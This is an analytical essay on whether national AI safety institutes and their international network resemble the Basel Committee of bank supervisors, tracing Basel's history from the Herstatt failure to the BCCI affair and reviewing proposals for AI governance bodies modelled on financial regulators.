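# Whether national AI safety institutes resemble the central bank clubs behind Basel

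## The two kinds of body and the five conditions

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes international standards for banks, above all on how much of their own money they must hold against losses. It is not based on a treaty, and its standards are not binding until national authorities adopt them, yet more than 100 jurisdictions have done so in some form. AI safety institutes are much younger government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The first were announced in 2023, and they have had an international network since November 2024, also without a treaty. Some writers on AI governance and some people who run AI companies hope that public bodies could do for AI what the financial bodies did for banking. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what made the financial bodies work and how much of it they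 had at the start.

### Central banks, supervisors and soft law

A central bank issues a country's currency, steers its interest rates and lends to commercial banks when other lenders will not. A bank supervisor is a public authority that inspects banks and can order changes, such as raising more capital or giving up a risky business. Some countries give both jobs to the central bank and others keep a separate agency for supervision, which is why the Basel Committee includes both central banks and separate supervisors.

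The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after a West German bank collapsed. It meets in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by 63 central banks and pays for the Committee's secretariat. The legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner counts 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions in her chapter on finance in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). Her chapter also covers the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments created from an older forum after the 2008 crisis. The FSB's members include finance ministries as well as central banks and supervisors, and it monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.

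Neither body can order a government to act. The Committee's charter gives its conclusions no legal force, although members commit to implementing its standards in full for banks that work across borders. Lawyers call this soft law, meaning agreed rules that bind no state until national authorities adopt them. In the United States, a standard that American officials have accepted in Basel becomes binding only after domestic agencies draft their own version, put it out for public comment and issue a final rule. The Committee relies on peer pressure instead. Since 2012, teams from several countries have compared members' national rules with the agreed text and published grades.

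The Committee is the standard example of a regulator network, in which officials of national agencies cooperate directly with their foreign counterparts, without a treaty. In a 1974 article, *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave an early account of direct contact between parts of different governments that cabinets and heads of government do not closely control. They observed that officials who meet often can come to feel like colleagues, especially if they share a profession. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international lawyer, argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that networks like these already did much of the governing across borders. Some networks exchange information, some help their members enforce national laws, and some align national rules.

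Keohane and Nye's definition of a network already includes one of the conditions usually credited for Basel's success: officials have some independence from their ministers. If ministers closely direct the officials, the meeting is ordinary diplomacy with technical staff.

### AI safety institutes and the Network

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the institutes as publicly funded bodies that do research, test models with the companies that make them, and write guidance. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024.

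The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published in December 2025, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members confirmed a change of name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK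 became its coordinator.

It is unclear how much of an organisation the Network is. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement, set no specific goals. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published shortly before the first meeting, pointed out that the Network was not a standard-setting body and had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. It suggested that the Network was better regarded as a gathering of entities than as an entity itself. The Basel Committee, by contrast, has a charter, a chair, a secretariat and a group of governors and heads of supervision above it. Governments can create a secretariat fairly easily. It is harder to change the fact that Basel's members have legal authority to supervise banks, while most of the institutes test models because the companies let them.

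### Who has compared AI governance with finance

The comparison is older than the Network. In August 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, called for "technoprudentialism", a mandate to find and reduce AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation, much as the FSB and similar bodies try to protect the financial system without stopping growth. They proposed three arrangements. One, modeled on the UN's climate panel, would establish the facts, and another would restrain the race between the United States and China. The third, based on the financial model, was a Geotechnology Stability Board, in which national regulators and international standard-setters would pool expertise to prevent or contain AI crises.

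The board Bremmer and Suleyman proposed would have more power than the FSB, whose charter creates no legal rights or obligations. It could take down an extremely dangerous open-source model or direct national authorities to do so. They also wanted AI companies to sign the agreements, whereas banks do not sit on the Basel Committee. The Basel Committee started with a small group, but Bremmer and Suleyman wanted every major AI power included from the beginning, because a single badly governed country could let a dangerous model loose.

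*Technoprudentialism* (2023), a companion definition from Bremmer's consultancy, Eurasia Group, attributed the success of financial bodies to their working "largely above normal politics", because everyone recognises how important financial stability is as a public good. Skinner's chapter is a good corrective because it presents this distance from politics as a standing weakness. Skinner credits the bodies with coordinating principles and ideas fairly well, but finds that they have little political accountability, that outsiders can hardly tell who sits in their working groups, and that this opacity makes capture by special interests easy. Stricter standards also attract more attention from legislators.

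Microsoft, an AI developer with an interest in the outcome, drew a cautious conclusion from the volume and the workshop behind it. Its foreword recommends asking which functions AI governance needs instead of looking for the one best institution to copy. The function it took from the FSB was managing emerging risks to global stability. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, which sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, likewise placed the FSB under stabilisation and emergency response. It put another financial body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, under coordination of policy and regulation. These early comparisons therefore mostly borrowed crisis management from the FSB, and Basel's gradual rule-writing got less attention.

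Adan and colleagues stayed closest to the Network as it exists and borrowed the least. They took two features from the FATF: secure channels for exchanging information, and membership tiers that might give Chinese experts or AI companies a limited place.

The comparisons of 2026 are more specific. *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* (Bennett, 2026), published in January, proposes the Basel Committee as a model for online safety regulators. These regulators had each struggled separately with Elon Musk's company xAI after its chatbot Grok produced fake nude images. Owen Bennett, a former official of the British regulator Ofcom, suggests that regulators agree on how and when companies must assess risks and how to judge the results, while each enforces its own law rather than a global rulebook. This is probably the closest match to what the Committee does, and it assumes that the members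 already have laws to enforce.

Pranav Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, went to the machinery instead, and matched six mechanisms of Basel III, the post-2008 version of the bank rules, with counterparts for models that AI companies use internally. Where Basel weights a bank's assets for risk, Mehta would calculate a model's "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous systems in the sector, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed ones. Both run from 0 to 1. A model with a higher score would need stronger safeguards, just as a bank needs more capital for riskier assets. Mehta acknowledges that a very capable model in complete isolation has a reach near zero and so scores as almost harmless. Setting a minimum value for R above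 some level of capability fixes this. National bodies such as the US centre and the UK institute would coordinate the system, first as a voluntary pilot and later under statute.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew on a different financial model in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He proposed an American standards body resembling FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would at first submit their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, and the scheme could then serve as a starting point for international standards. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis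 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a proposal also modelled on FINRA, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. However, FINRA is a national body, so it is of little use as a model for cooperation between countries.

Nearly all of these proposals are modeled on mature institutions (the FSB after 2008, Basel III and today's FINRA). Because the Network is two years old, the early Basel Committee is a fairer comparison, but few of the people who invoke Basel make it.

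### What would count as success

"Basel worked" can mean that the members agreed on a common standard, that national authorities put it into binding rules, or that firms behaved differently because of it. Anyone can check the first by reading the standard and the second by reading statutes and regulations. The third is the hardest to establish because it requires some idea of what the firms would have done otherwise.

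Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A government can copy a rule into law without enforcing it, and a firm can satisfy the wording while carrying the same risk in another form. The FATF makes this distinction in its country reviews, which, according to Skinner, examine whether the laws are in place (technical compliance) separately from whether they work (effectiveness).

For AI, agreement might mean a common test of how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Adoption would mean that governments require developers to run the test. Changed conduct would mean that a developer delays, alters or withholds a model because of the result.

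### The five conditions and how to test for them

Five conditions recur in explanations of Basel's success. Each is vague enough that a generous observer could find it in almost any body, so each needs a test that a body could fail.

| Condition | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Legal powers | A law lets the authority demand information from a firm, inspect it and order it to change, whether or not the firm agrees |
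| Independence | Who appoints and dismisses the head, who pays, who can give instructions, and who decides what the body publishes |
| Shared professional culture | Officials have similar training and careers, accept the same kinds of evidence, and stay long enough to know their foreign counterparts |
| Confidentiality | A legal gateway lets the authority pass secret information about a firm to a named kind of recipient, the recipient must protect it, and such information does in fact pass |
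| A clear metric | A published method gives different authorities the same figure for the same firm, and a known threshold has consequences |

Legal powers and independence belong to the members. The Basel Committee has never been able to order a bank to do anything, but the authorities that send people to it can. The Network's own lack of powers is therefore weak evidence against a resemblance, which depends more on what each institute can do in its own country.

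A body may lack independence from ministers or from the firms it watches. Hassabis's proposed standards body would get most of its money from industry, which would make its funding less independent even if experts from outside the companies sat on its board. A body may also be independent on some of the four questions but not others. For example, a government can let an agency publish what it likes and still keep the power to dismiss its head at will.

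Legal powers affect how safely a body can share confidential information. A supervisor that can compel a bank to open its books keeps that power after sharing what it found with a colleague abroad, but an institute that depends on a company's goodwill may lose its access if it does the same. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to make voluntary testing agreements if they knew that institutes would share the results.

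The metric in banking is the capital ratio, a bank's own funds divided by its assets, with each asset weighted for risk. In 2024, CSIS hoped the Network would supply a comparable common measure, on which each country could choose its own level of strictness. A shared list of tests would not be enough if two institutes could run them on the same model and get different results.

### Present is not the same as necessary

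The Basel Committee had certain features when its rules spread, but this does not show that the rules needed those features to spread. A feature may have helped the rules succeed, or it may have had no effect. It may also have resulted from their success, since supervisors who have worked together for ten years tend to think alike, and a legislature may open a legal gateway because a working club already exists to use it.

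A condition that arose only after governments had agreed on and adopted the standard cannot explain why they did so, though it may explain why the standard lasted. For conditions that were present from the start, the evidence has to come from other regulator clubs that lacked one of them. Even that evidence calls for caution, since people study Basel because it succeeded, and it had advantages besides the five conditions, including banking crises that frightened governments into acting.

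International bodies often develop slowly. *International AI Institutions* recounts how the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. The review also reports the objection that there may not be forty years to do the same for AI. The Basel Committee was quicker, but still took nearly fourteen years, from the end of 1974 to July 1988, to produce its first capital accord.

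## 1974 to 1983: what the founding central bankers had and lacked

On 26 June 1974, the West German bank supervisor withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily in foreign exchange trading. Herstatt was only the country's 35th biggest bank. But its closure led banks in several financial centres to delay payments to each other, which threatened to block the international payment system, according to Bank Underground's *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* (2015). The two largest American bank failures since the Great Depression also happened in 1973 and 1974, and Britain had a crisis among its smaller lenders. The Group of Ten's central bank governors responded by founding the Basel Committee, which first met in February 1975, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

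The founding members came from twelve countries: the Group of Ten (Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany), Luxembourg and Switzerland. Banks from these countries did roughly 90 per cent of international banking, so a small group could cover most of it. Each country was to send two delegates. About half came from supervision and half from the foreign exchange departments of central banks, according to the historian Drach's *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (2018). The delegates had real authority at home, but in Basel they served as the governors' experts and reported to them.

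### The governors knew each other, the supervisors did not

The governors did share a culture, which is probably the condition that people credit most readily. They met at the BIS about ten times a year for private talks and long dinners, and in the 1960s they had repeatedly lent to each other to defend their currencies. Their institutions also had much the same basic functions.

The delegates to the new Committee started with much less in common. Drach, who worked from the minutes, describes the early Committee as a club for people who did not know each other very well. Its aim was to exchange ideas and information, not to harmonise national rules. Supervision differed radically from country to country.

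Charles Goodhart (2011) wrote the main history of the Committee, using its archives and interviews with many participants. By his count, 127 people attended between 1975 and the end of 1987. Drach traced the careers of 50 of them. The sample over-represents people who later rose high enough to leave a record, and it includes every French delegate but almost no Japanese ones. Among the 34 whose education is known, 22 had studied law and 20 economics, with some overlap. Only three are known to have held a doctorate in economics. None had a qualification in bank supervision, because no specific training existed yet.

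They had learned the work inside their own institutions, often over a whole career. Gérard Aubanel, one of the first French delegates, joined the Banque de France in 1945 and retired in 1983. Huib Muller worked at the Dutch central bank from 1964 to 1991. About half of the 50 had worked abroad for a year or more, or sat on several other international bodies. Most of the rest had national careers. Thirteen had some experience in private business, which was more common among the Americans than the French.

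Officials with long careers at home had not always known their Basel colleagues for long. Canada sent four delegates in thirteen years, whereas the United States and Japan sent 22 each. The American figure is high partly because its delegations were larger. Japanese officials moved quickly between posts at the central bank and the finance ministry, so few of them stayed long enough to know their foreign colleagues well. The Europeans had an advantage because supervisors from the European Economic Community already met in an informal body called the Groupe de Contact, and at least seven people belonged to both groups at some point.

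Much of the shared culture came later, and some of it was deliberate. The chairman hosted dinners, and members arranged some meetings outside Basel. From 1979, the Committee held large conferences, which usually drew delegates from about a hundred countries. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, who became chairman in 1977, said in 1981 that it was good for as many supervisors as possible to feel part of a larger "family". Members also helped set up regional groups of supervisors in the Gulf, Latin America and elsewhere. By the first capital accord in 1988, supervisors had a much stronger sense of being a profession than in 1975, partly because of the Committee.

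### Kapstein's doubts about shared beliefs

A stronger version of the cultural explanation says that the members agreed because they understood the problem in the same way. The usual term for such a group is an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the idea, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things:

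1. values that give them a reason to act
2. beliefs about what causes the problems in their field
3. standards for judging whether a claim is valid
4. a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they apply to those problems.

Such a group matters most when governments are uncertain. Ministers who do not understand a technical problem ask the experts what is happening and what would serve the national interest. If experts in several countries give the same answer, their governments are more likely to adopt similar policies, even without pressure from a powerful state.

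In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, the political scientist Ethan Kapstein (1989) had already explained why bank supervisors found it hard to agree even when they saw the same danger. Governments wanted their banks to be safe but also able to compete abroad, and the two aims conflicted. He compared two banks of the same size, with assets of $100, where one has capital of $5 and its rival has half as much. To pay shareholders a 50 per cent return, the better-capitalised bank must earn $2.50 but its rival only $1.25, so the rival can charge customers less. A supervisor who requires more capital makes the country's banks safer but puts them at a disadvantage unless other supervisors do the same.

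Shared knowledge does not remove this problem, because two supervisors may agree that thin capital is dangerous and still each prefer that the other move first. In 1989, Kapstein attributed the capital agreement to a combination of changes in the market, a growing consensus about the risks, and leadership by the United States and Britain.

Three years later, Kapstein (1992) put more weight on leadership, attributing the eventual standard to the political power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain. In *Between power and purpose*, written for the same journal issue as Haas's introduction, he found that central bankers in the early 1980s agreed that a run on one international bank could cause a global catastrophe, but did not at first agree on what to do about it. In Haas's terms, they shared a causal belief but lacked a common policy enterprise. Kapstein did not present them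 as an epistemic community, and Haas also set the bank regulators apart from the main cases in the issue.

The Committee's records from before 1988 mostly support Kapstein's view. Some economists have since called the Committee a prototypical epistemic community, which may be true of its later years. But according to Drach, France, Japan and West Germany all opposed the work on common capital rules that began in 1984, even though their officials had by then attended the same meetings for nine years.

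An earlier episode fits him less well. In the 1970s, many supervisors judged a bank without counting its foreign subsidiaries, so a bank could escape a limit at home by moving business into one. The remedy was consolidation, or assessing a parent bank and its subsidiaries together. Hugo Coljé, a Dutch central bank official, presented a paper on it to the Committee in October 1977. Most members agreed during 1978 that consolidation was desirable, and the governors strongly endorsed it that December. The United States favoured the idea early on, but a small country made the first proposal and the Groupe de Contact did most of the initial work.

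Professional agreement seems to have been enough to get a supervisory method accepted in principle, but it had less influence once the method became costly. Swiss banks resisted consolidation because several turned out to have too little capital once their foreign subsidiaries were included. The capital rules put much more money at stake, and Kapstein's explanation looks stronger for them.

### Legal powers and the British exception

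The Bank of England provided the Committee's first two chairmen, George Blunden and Peter Cooke, who led it until 1988. When Blunden became chairman, the Bank supervised mostly by custom. The main statute was the Bank of England Act 1946, which let it request information from banks and make recommendations to them. The Bank could issue directions only if the Treasury authorised it, as the Bank of England's *The second banking crisis and the BoE's support operations* explained in 1978.

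According to the Bank of England's *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions*, also from 1978, the Bank's Discount Office handled day-to-day supervision. The office had grown out of the Bank's nineteenth-century trade in bills of exchange. Officials analysed a bank's annual accounts and then usually talked to its senior managers about the character and quality of the business. They also kept track of the managers' reputations, which the Bank regarded as one of the best guides to whether a firm was sound.

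Such a system works only if banks have a reason to cooperate, and British banks had several. The Bank of England could lend to them in an emergency, it dealt with them daily in the money markets, and its good opinion affected their standing with other banks. In the Bank's *Supervision and central banking* (1987), its deputy governor argued that this authority was distinct from the Bank's statutory powers and added to them.

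Informal supervision was weakest outside the circle of established banks that the Discount Office watched, and the lenders that got into trouble in late 1973 were mostly outside it. The Bank first extended its informal supervision to more of these lenders, and Parliament then gave it formal powers in the Banking Act, which received Royal Assent on 4 April 1979. Three months later Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, told the House of Commons that the Bank had long supervised the main banks on a non-statutory basis, according to Hansard's *Secondary banking safeguards*. Britain was the last of the developed economies to formalise supervision. For its first four years, the Committee had a chairman whose institution had little legal power to supervise banks.

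The other countries had legal powers, though often not at the central bank. In West Germany, a federal supervisory office in Berlin, not the Bundesbank, licensed banks and closed Herstatt. Swiss banks answered to a Federal Banking Commission and Japanese ones to the Ministry of Finance. France had a Banks' Control Commission, which was subordinate to the central bank. The United States divided supervision among the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which licenses national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Comptroller's office sent nobody to Basel until 1978, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent nobody until 1984, so for several years the Federal Reserve represented a system it only partly controlled.

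Even strong legal powers did not always cover what the authorities had agreed in Basel. West Germany still had no legal framework for consolidation in 1981, and its officials had relied since 1979 on a gentlemen's agreement with the banks. In France, supervisors could apply the method from 1979 but did not have to. The German arrangement was fairly close to that of an AI safety institute that tests models with the developers' permission. Unlike the institute, though, the German office could take away a bank's licence, so the banks had good reason to keep an informal promise.

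Membership also made weak authorities a little stronger. Blunden told the Committee in December 1975 that members could legitimately use its recommendations to strengthen their position with their own banks. In June 1978 Danielsson, a Swedish delegate who had failed to convince his colleagues at home that consolidation was desirable, wanted a report to the governors because it would give the idea more weight. This added influence may be one reason why informal supervisors found the Committee worth attending.

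### Independence on paper and in practice

Central bank independence usually means freedom from ministers in setting monetary policy, and in 1974 the founding members differed widely in how much they had. The 1957 law that created the Bundesbank freed it from government instructions. The Federal Reserve's governors in Washington had fourteen-year terms, and the system paid its costs from its own income, so it did not depend on Congress for a budget. The Bank of England was much less independent. The Treasury could give it directions under the 1946 Act, and in practice the chancellor decided interest rates. The Banque de France carried out policy within limits set by the government, which appointed its governor and could dismiss him at any time.

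Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini measured such differences in a 1991 article, *Political and Monetary Institutions and Public Financial Policies in the Industrial Countries*. Their index of political independence gives one point for each of eight legal safeguards, such as a governor's term of more than five years or the right to set monetary policy without government approval. West Germany and the Netherlands scored 6, and Switzerland and the United States 5. Canada and Italy scored 4, France 2, and Belgium, Japan and the United Kingdom 1. Most of the central bank laws behind these scores were already in force when Herstatt failed in 1974.

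The scores are only a rough guide to the independence of bank supervisors, because a central bank can be free to set interest rates and have no say over bank licences. In West Germany, the clearest case, the Bundesbank had one of the highest scores, but the office that licensed banks came under the finance ministry. The American Comptroller's office was part of the Treasury, and in Japan the ministry itself was the supervisor. Several of the strongest supervisors in the Basel group were therefore not independent, in the sense of being free from government instructions.

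In practice the delegates had more freedom than their statutes suggest. The governors seldom interfered in the Committee's affairs, partly because they found bank supervision esoteric, and they could not have written its reports themselves. Drach adds that some delegates did not work for central banks and so did not answer to the governors. This freedom shrank once the Committee took up capital rules in 1984, because the stakes were higher and the governors put considerable pressure on it. The Committee's early independence therefore came largely from the obscurity of its subject, which no statute can guarantee and which AI testing has never had.

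Legal independence also does not predict which countries pushed for common capital rules. The two leaders, the United States and Britain, scored 5 and 1. The three main opponents, West Germany, France and Japan, scored 6, 2 and 1. These scores show no sign of an effect, though five countries are too few to rule one out.

### Who had what in 1974

The table covers seven of the twelve founding countries. It uses the continuity of each country's delegates over the following years as a proxy for culture, because the supervisors had barely met in 1974. The last column gives the 1991 index of central bank independence.

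| Country | Shared culture | Legal powers over banks | Independence (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes: provided both chairmen up to 1988 | Weak: mostly custom until 1979 | 1 |
| United States | Partly: 22 delegates, but one attended from 1975 to 1982 | Yes: three agencies, of which only the Federal Reserve attended before 1978 | 5 |
| West Germany | Yes: one official attended from 1975 to 1990 | Yes: a federal office separate from the Bundesbank | 6 |
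| France | Yes: seven delegates, mostly with careers at the central bank | Yes: a commission under the central bank | 2 |
| Japan | Weak: 22 delegates, who changed posts quickly | Yes: the Ministry of Finance | 1 |
| Switzerland | Yes: one official attended from 1976 to 1986 | Yes: a federal commission separate from the central bank | 5 |
| Netherlands | Yes: delegates also active in the European group | Yes: the central bank | 6 |

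Only the Dutch central bank clearly combined all three conditions. This may have helped it take the initiative, since Dutch officials wrote both the paper on consolidation and the first draft of the Concordat, the 1975 agreement on how home and host authorities should divide their work. But the Bank of England ran the Committee even though it had weak legal powers and almost no formal independence, so not all three conditions can have been necessary for founding the club or for its first agreements.

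Formal central bank independence was not necessary for agreement on the 1988 capital accord. Britain, France and Japan all signed up while their central banks were still legally subordinate to the government, and most of them gained independence only in the 1990s. The case that legal powers were also unnecessary is much weaker. Britain was the only country that clearly lacked them in 1974, and it passed its Banking Act nine years before the accord. Every country in the table that agreed to the capital standard had a domestic authority that could impose it on banks.

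The British exception also depended on the Bank of England's other sources of influence, since banks that ignored its advice risked their standing with the institution they would turn to in a crisis. An AI institute with neither legal powers nor something developers need would start from a weaker position than the Bank of England did in 1974.

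## 1975 to 1992: how supervisors came to share confidential information

By the 1970s, banks operated in more countries than any one authority could supervise. American banks had 131 foreign branches in 1960 and nearly 800 in 1980, according to *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office. Each branch answered to both the home authority, which supervised the whole bank, and the host authority of the country where the branch did business.

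Either the home or the host authority could miss a loss. Home authorities usually learned about foreign offices from the bank's head office, in figures for the whole group. The Basel Committee's *Information Flows Between Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1990) explained that a problem in one office could look too small to matter in those figures and still grow into a serious loss. The host authority was closer and might notice that local managers were incompetent or were sending head office false figures, but it could not always judge what the home authority would want to know. It could also miss problems elsewhere in the bank, because a branch can look healthy while the bank as a whole is failing.

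### The 1975 Concordat

The Committee first responded by dividing the work between authorities. The Concordat, dated 26 September 1975, started from the principle that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision. It treated liquidity (whether a bank can make its payments on time) separately from solvency (whether its assets are worth more than its debts). The table shows which authority had main responsibility for each, and how the Committee changed the division in 1983.

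| Type of foreign office | Liquidity | Solvency, 1975 | Solvency, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch: legally part of the parent bank | Host | Home | Home |
| Subsidiary: a separate company that the parent controls | Host | Host | Home and host jointly |
| Joint venture: a separate bank with several parents | Host | Host | Normally host |

The host authority supervised liquidity because it depends on local markets and only a local authority can monitor it continuously. The home authority supervised the solvency of branches because a branch cannot be solvent if its parent is not. Responsibility for subsidiaries was harder to assign. A parent bank has no legal duty to rescue a subsidiary but may feel morally bound to, so the home authority had to take that risk into account even in 1975.

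The members could not agree on clear-cut rules, so they called these guidelines. They also wanted host authorities to pass on copies of banks' reports, and either to let home authorities inspect their own banks' foreign offices or to inspect those offices on their behalf. According to the full text, reprinted in Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981), a set of conference papers, secrecy laws in host countries often prevented authorities from passing reports on. Many members wanted those laws changed.

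The Committee kept the Concordat private until March 1981, although little in it needed protecting. It named no bank, and the Committee had always meant to send the guidelines to supervisors in other countries. Blunden (1977), in *International co-operation in banking supervision*, even explained most of its substance to a summer school for bankers in Stockholm. The most likely reason for the delay is habit. The Concordat was a report to the governors, who made the final decision on which papers the Committee could release, and an American representative told the GAO that the governors tended to be conservative about releasing them.

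### Banco Ambrosiano and the 1983 revision

The Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano failed in 1982, along with its Luxembourg subsidiary, Banco Ambrosiano Holdings. The subsidiary was technically a holding company, not a bank, so neither country supervised it or took responsibility for it. In 1975 the Committee had foreseen that two authorities might define a bank differently, but it had not told supervisors what to do in that case. Italy and Luxembourg also had no provision for consolidated supervision, according to a European Commission proposal in the Ente Luigi Einaudi papers.

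The Committee had been reluctant to reopen the Concordat, but Ambrosiano helped to change that. The text was also out of date, since the governors had endorsed consolidation in 1978. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) gave home authorities joint responsibility for the solvency of foreign subsidiaries. If a bank owned other companies through a holding company, its home authority was to ensure that the holding company was adequately supervised, or stop the bank from operating it. Host authorities were to report serious problems to the home authority immediately, and home authorities were to warn hosts of trouble at a parent bank that might spread to its foreign offices.

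Members promised only to work towards these aims "according to the means available to them". They also acknowledged that bank secrecy might prevent a home authority from seeing all the information it needed.

### Discretion, legal secrecy and gateways

Confidentiality among supervisors can mean discretion, where members trust one another not to repeat outside the meeting what colleagues tell them. It can also mean a legal duty not to reveal data about a firm except through a legal gateway, which usually requires legislation.

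The Committee's members were discreet almost from the start. Blunden, its chairman, explained that early warnings came partly from market reports and from what banks told their supervisors in confidence. A supervisor could pass on an unconfirmed report much more easily to someone he knew well, who would treat it as unconfirmed. When a small group of banks around the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud collapsed in 1976, supervisors in four countries handled the collapse together, with little effect on the markets. Blunden credited the relationships they had formed in Basel. As chairman he was not a neutral judge, but he also acknowledged that some authorities were not free to talk at all.

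The main legal obstacle was bank secrecy laws, which protect customers by restricting who can see their accounts. The Basel Committee noted in 1990 that these laws did not stop supervisors from discussing a bank's managers or internal controls, and that statistics from foreign branches generally reached the home authority. Some host countries' laws did block information about named customers of subsidiaries, but most of it concerned deposits, which supervisors seldom needed to see. A few banking centres also protected the names of borrowers. This was more serious, because without those names a home authority cannot tell whether several parts of a group have lent to the same weak company.

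Most Committee members the GAO interviewed in the mid-1980s did not see secrecy law as a significant obstacle to getting the data they needed. Even so, the Committee had circulated papers on the problem in 1980 and 1981, and governments were gradually changing their laws. Blunden reported in 1977 that several countries had given their supervisors power to pass information abroad, or planned to, since the Committee first recommended it. In 1982 a group of offshore centres agreed not to obstruct information flowing from local offices to their parent banks. A European directive of 1983 gave member states until July 1985 to remove legal obstacles to the information exchanges that consolidation required.

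In 1990, the Committee said that most major banking centres had changed their laws in recent years to let supervisors share confidential information. Many of the founders therefore lacked these legal gateways at first. They agreed on both versions of the Concordat while the gateways were still incomplete, and the Committee's own recommendations probably helped to bring about the changes in law.

Much of the April 1990 supplement to the Concordat dealt with ordinary reasons why supervisors told each other so little. Host authorities were short of staff and unsure what information would be useful. Home authorities saw little need to ask about a small office that was not causing concern. The Committee asked hosts to check that the home authority had no objection before licensing a foreign bank, and to report material problems without waiting for a request. It asked home authorities to confide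 in hosts even on sensitive matters, such as a coming change of ownership.

The Committee also urged countries with restrictive secrecy laws to amend them, on four conditions:

1. The recipient uses the information only to supervise financial institutions and does not give it to officials who do other work.
2. Information can flow in both directions, though the two sides need not exchange exactly the same details.
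3. The law protects the information, except in a criminal prosecution.
4. The recipient consults the sender, where possible, before acting on it.

These conditions made sharing information safer because the sender kept some control over what happened to it. Like the rest of the supplement, they were best practice and not legal requirements.

### BCCI: information without action

Fifteen months later, on 5 July 1991, supervisors closed most of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). It owed creditors more than £10 billion, according to Leighton's *Rounding up the black sheep*, and its managers had hidden a huge fraud.

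BCCI's structure left no authority in charge of the whole group. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the affair, says that Luxembourg had chartered the holding company and one of the main banking subsidiaries but did not supervise the whole group, because neither company did any banking there. The Cayman Islands, BCCI's other legal home, did not regulate the banks they licensed. BCCI seems to have run most of its worldwide business from London, where the Bank of England regarded it as a foreign bank. This was consistent with the Concordat, which made the home authority mainly responsible for a branch's solvency. That arrangement worked badly when little of the bank's business was in its home country.

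Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain tried to fill the gap with a college, a standing group of authorities that each supervised a part of BCCI. It first met in May 1988, a Treasury minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1991). The supervisors had long wanted a better view of BCCI as a whole, and got the opportunity when it appointed Price Waterhouse as its single auditor in late 1987. Other authorities, including Hong Kong's, joined later. The college compared information and pressed BCCI to adopt a simpler structure, but each member was still responsible only for its own part of the bank. The Independent reported a letter in which Masihur Rahman, a co-founder of BCCI, claimed that the Bank of England had led the college in all but name. He was accusing the Bank and the auditors of negligence at the time, so he had reason to overstate the Bank's role.

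The fullest official account of what the British authorities knew about BCCI is Lord Justice Bingham's report of October 1992. According to the government's summary to Parliament (Hansard, 1992), the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long, and communication had been poor. *Bingham Report on BCCI* (The Independent, 1992) reports that the auditors raised concerns between January and April 1990, and that Bingham found the Bank had exaggerated the legal conditions it had to meet before it could act. It also reports that he called the Bank's approach "deficient" and thought the Bank depended too much on the auditors.

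The US Senate subcommittee was harsher. According to The Independent, it charged that the Bank of England and Price Waterhouse had made a deal in April 1990 with Abu Dhabi, BCCI's main backer, that let the fraud continue for another 15 months.

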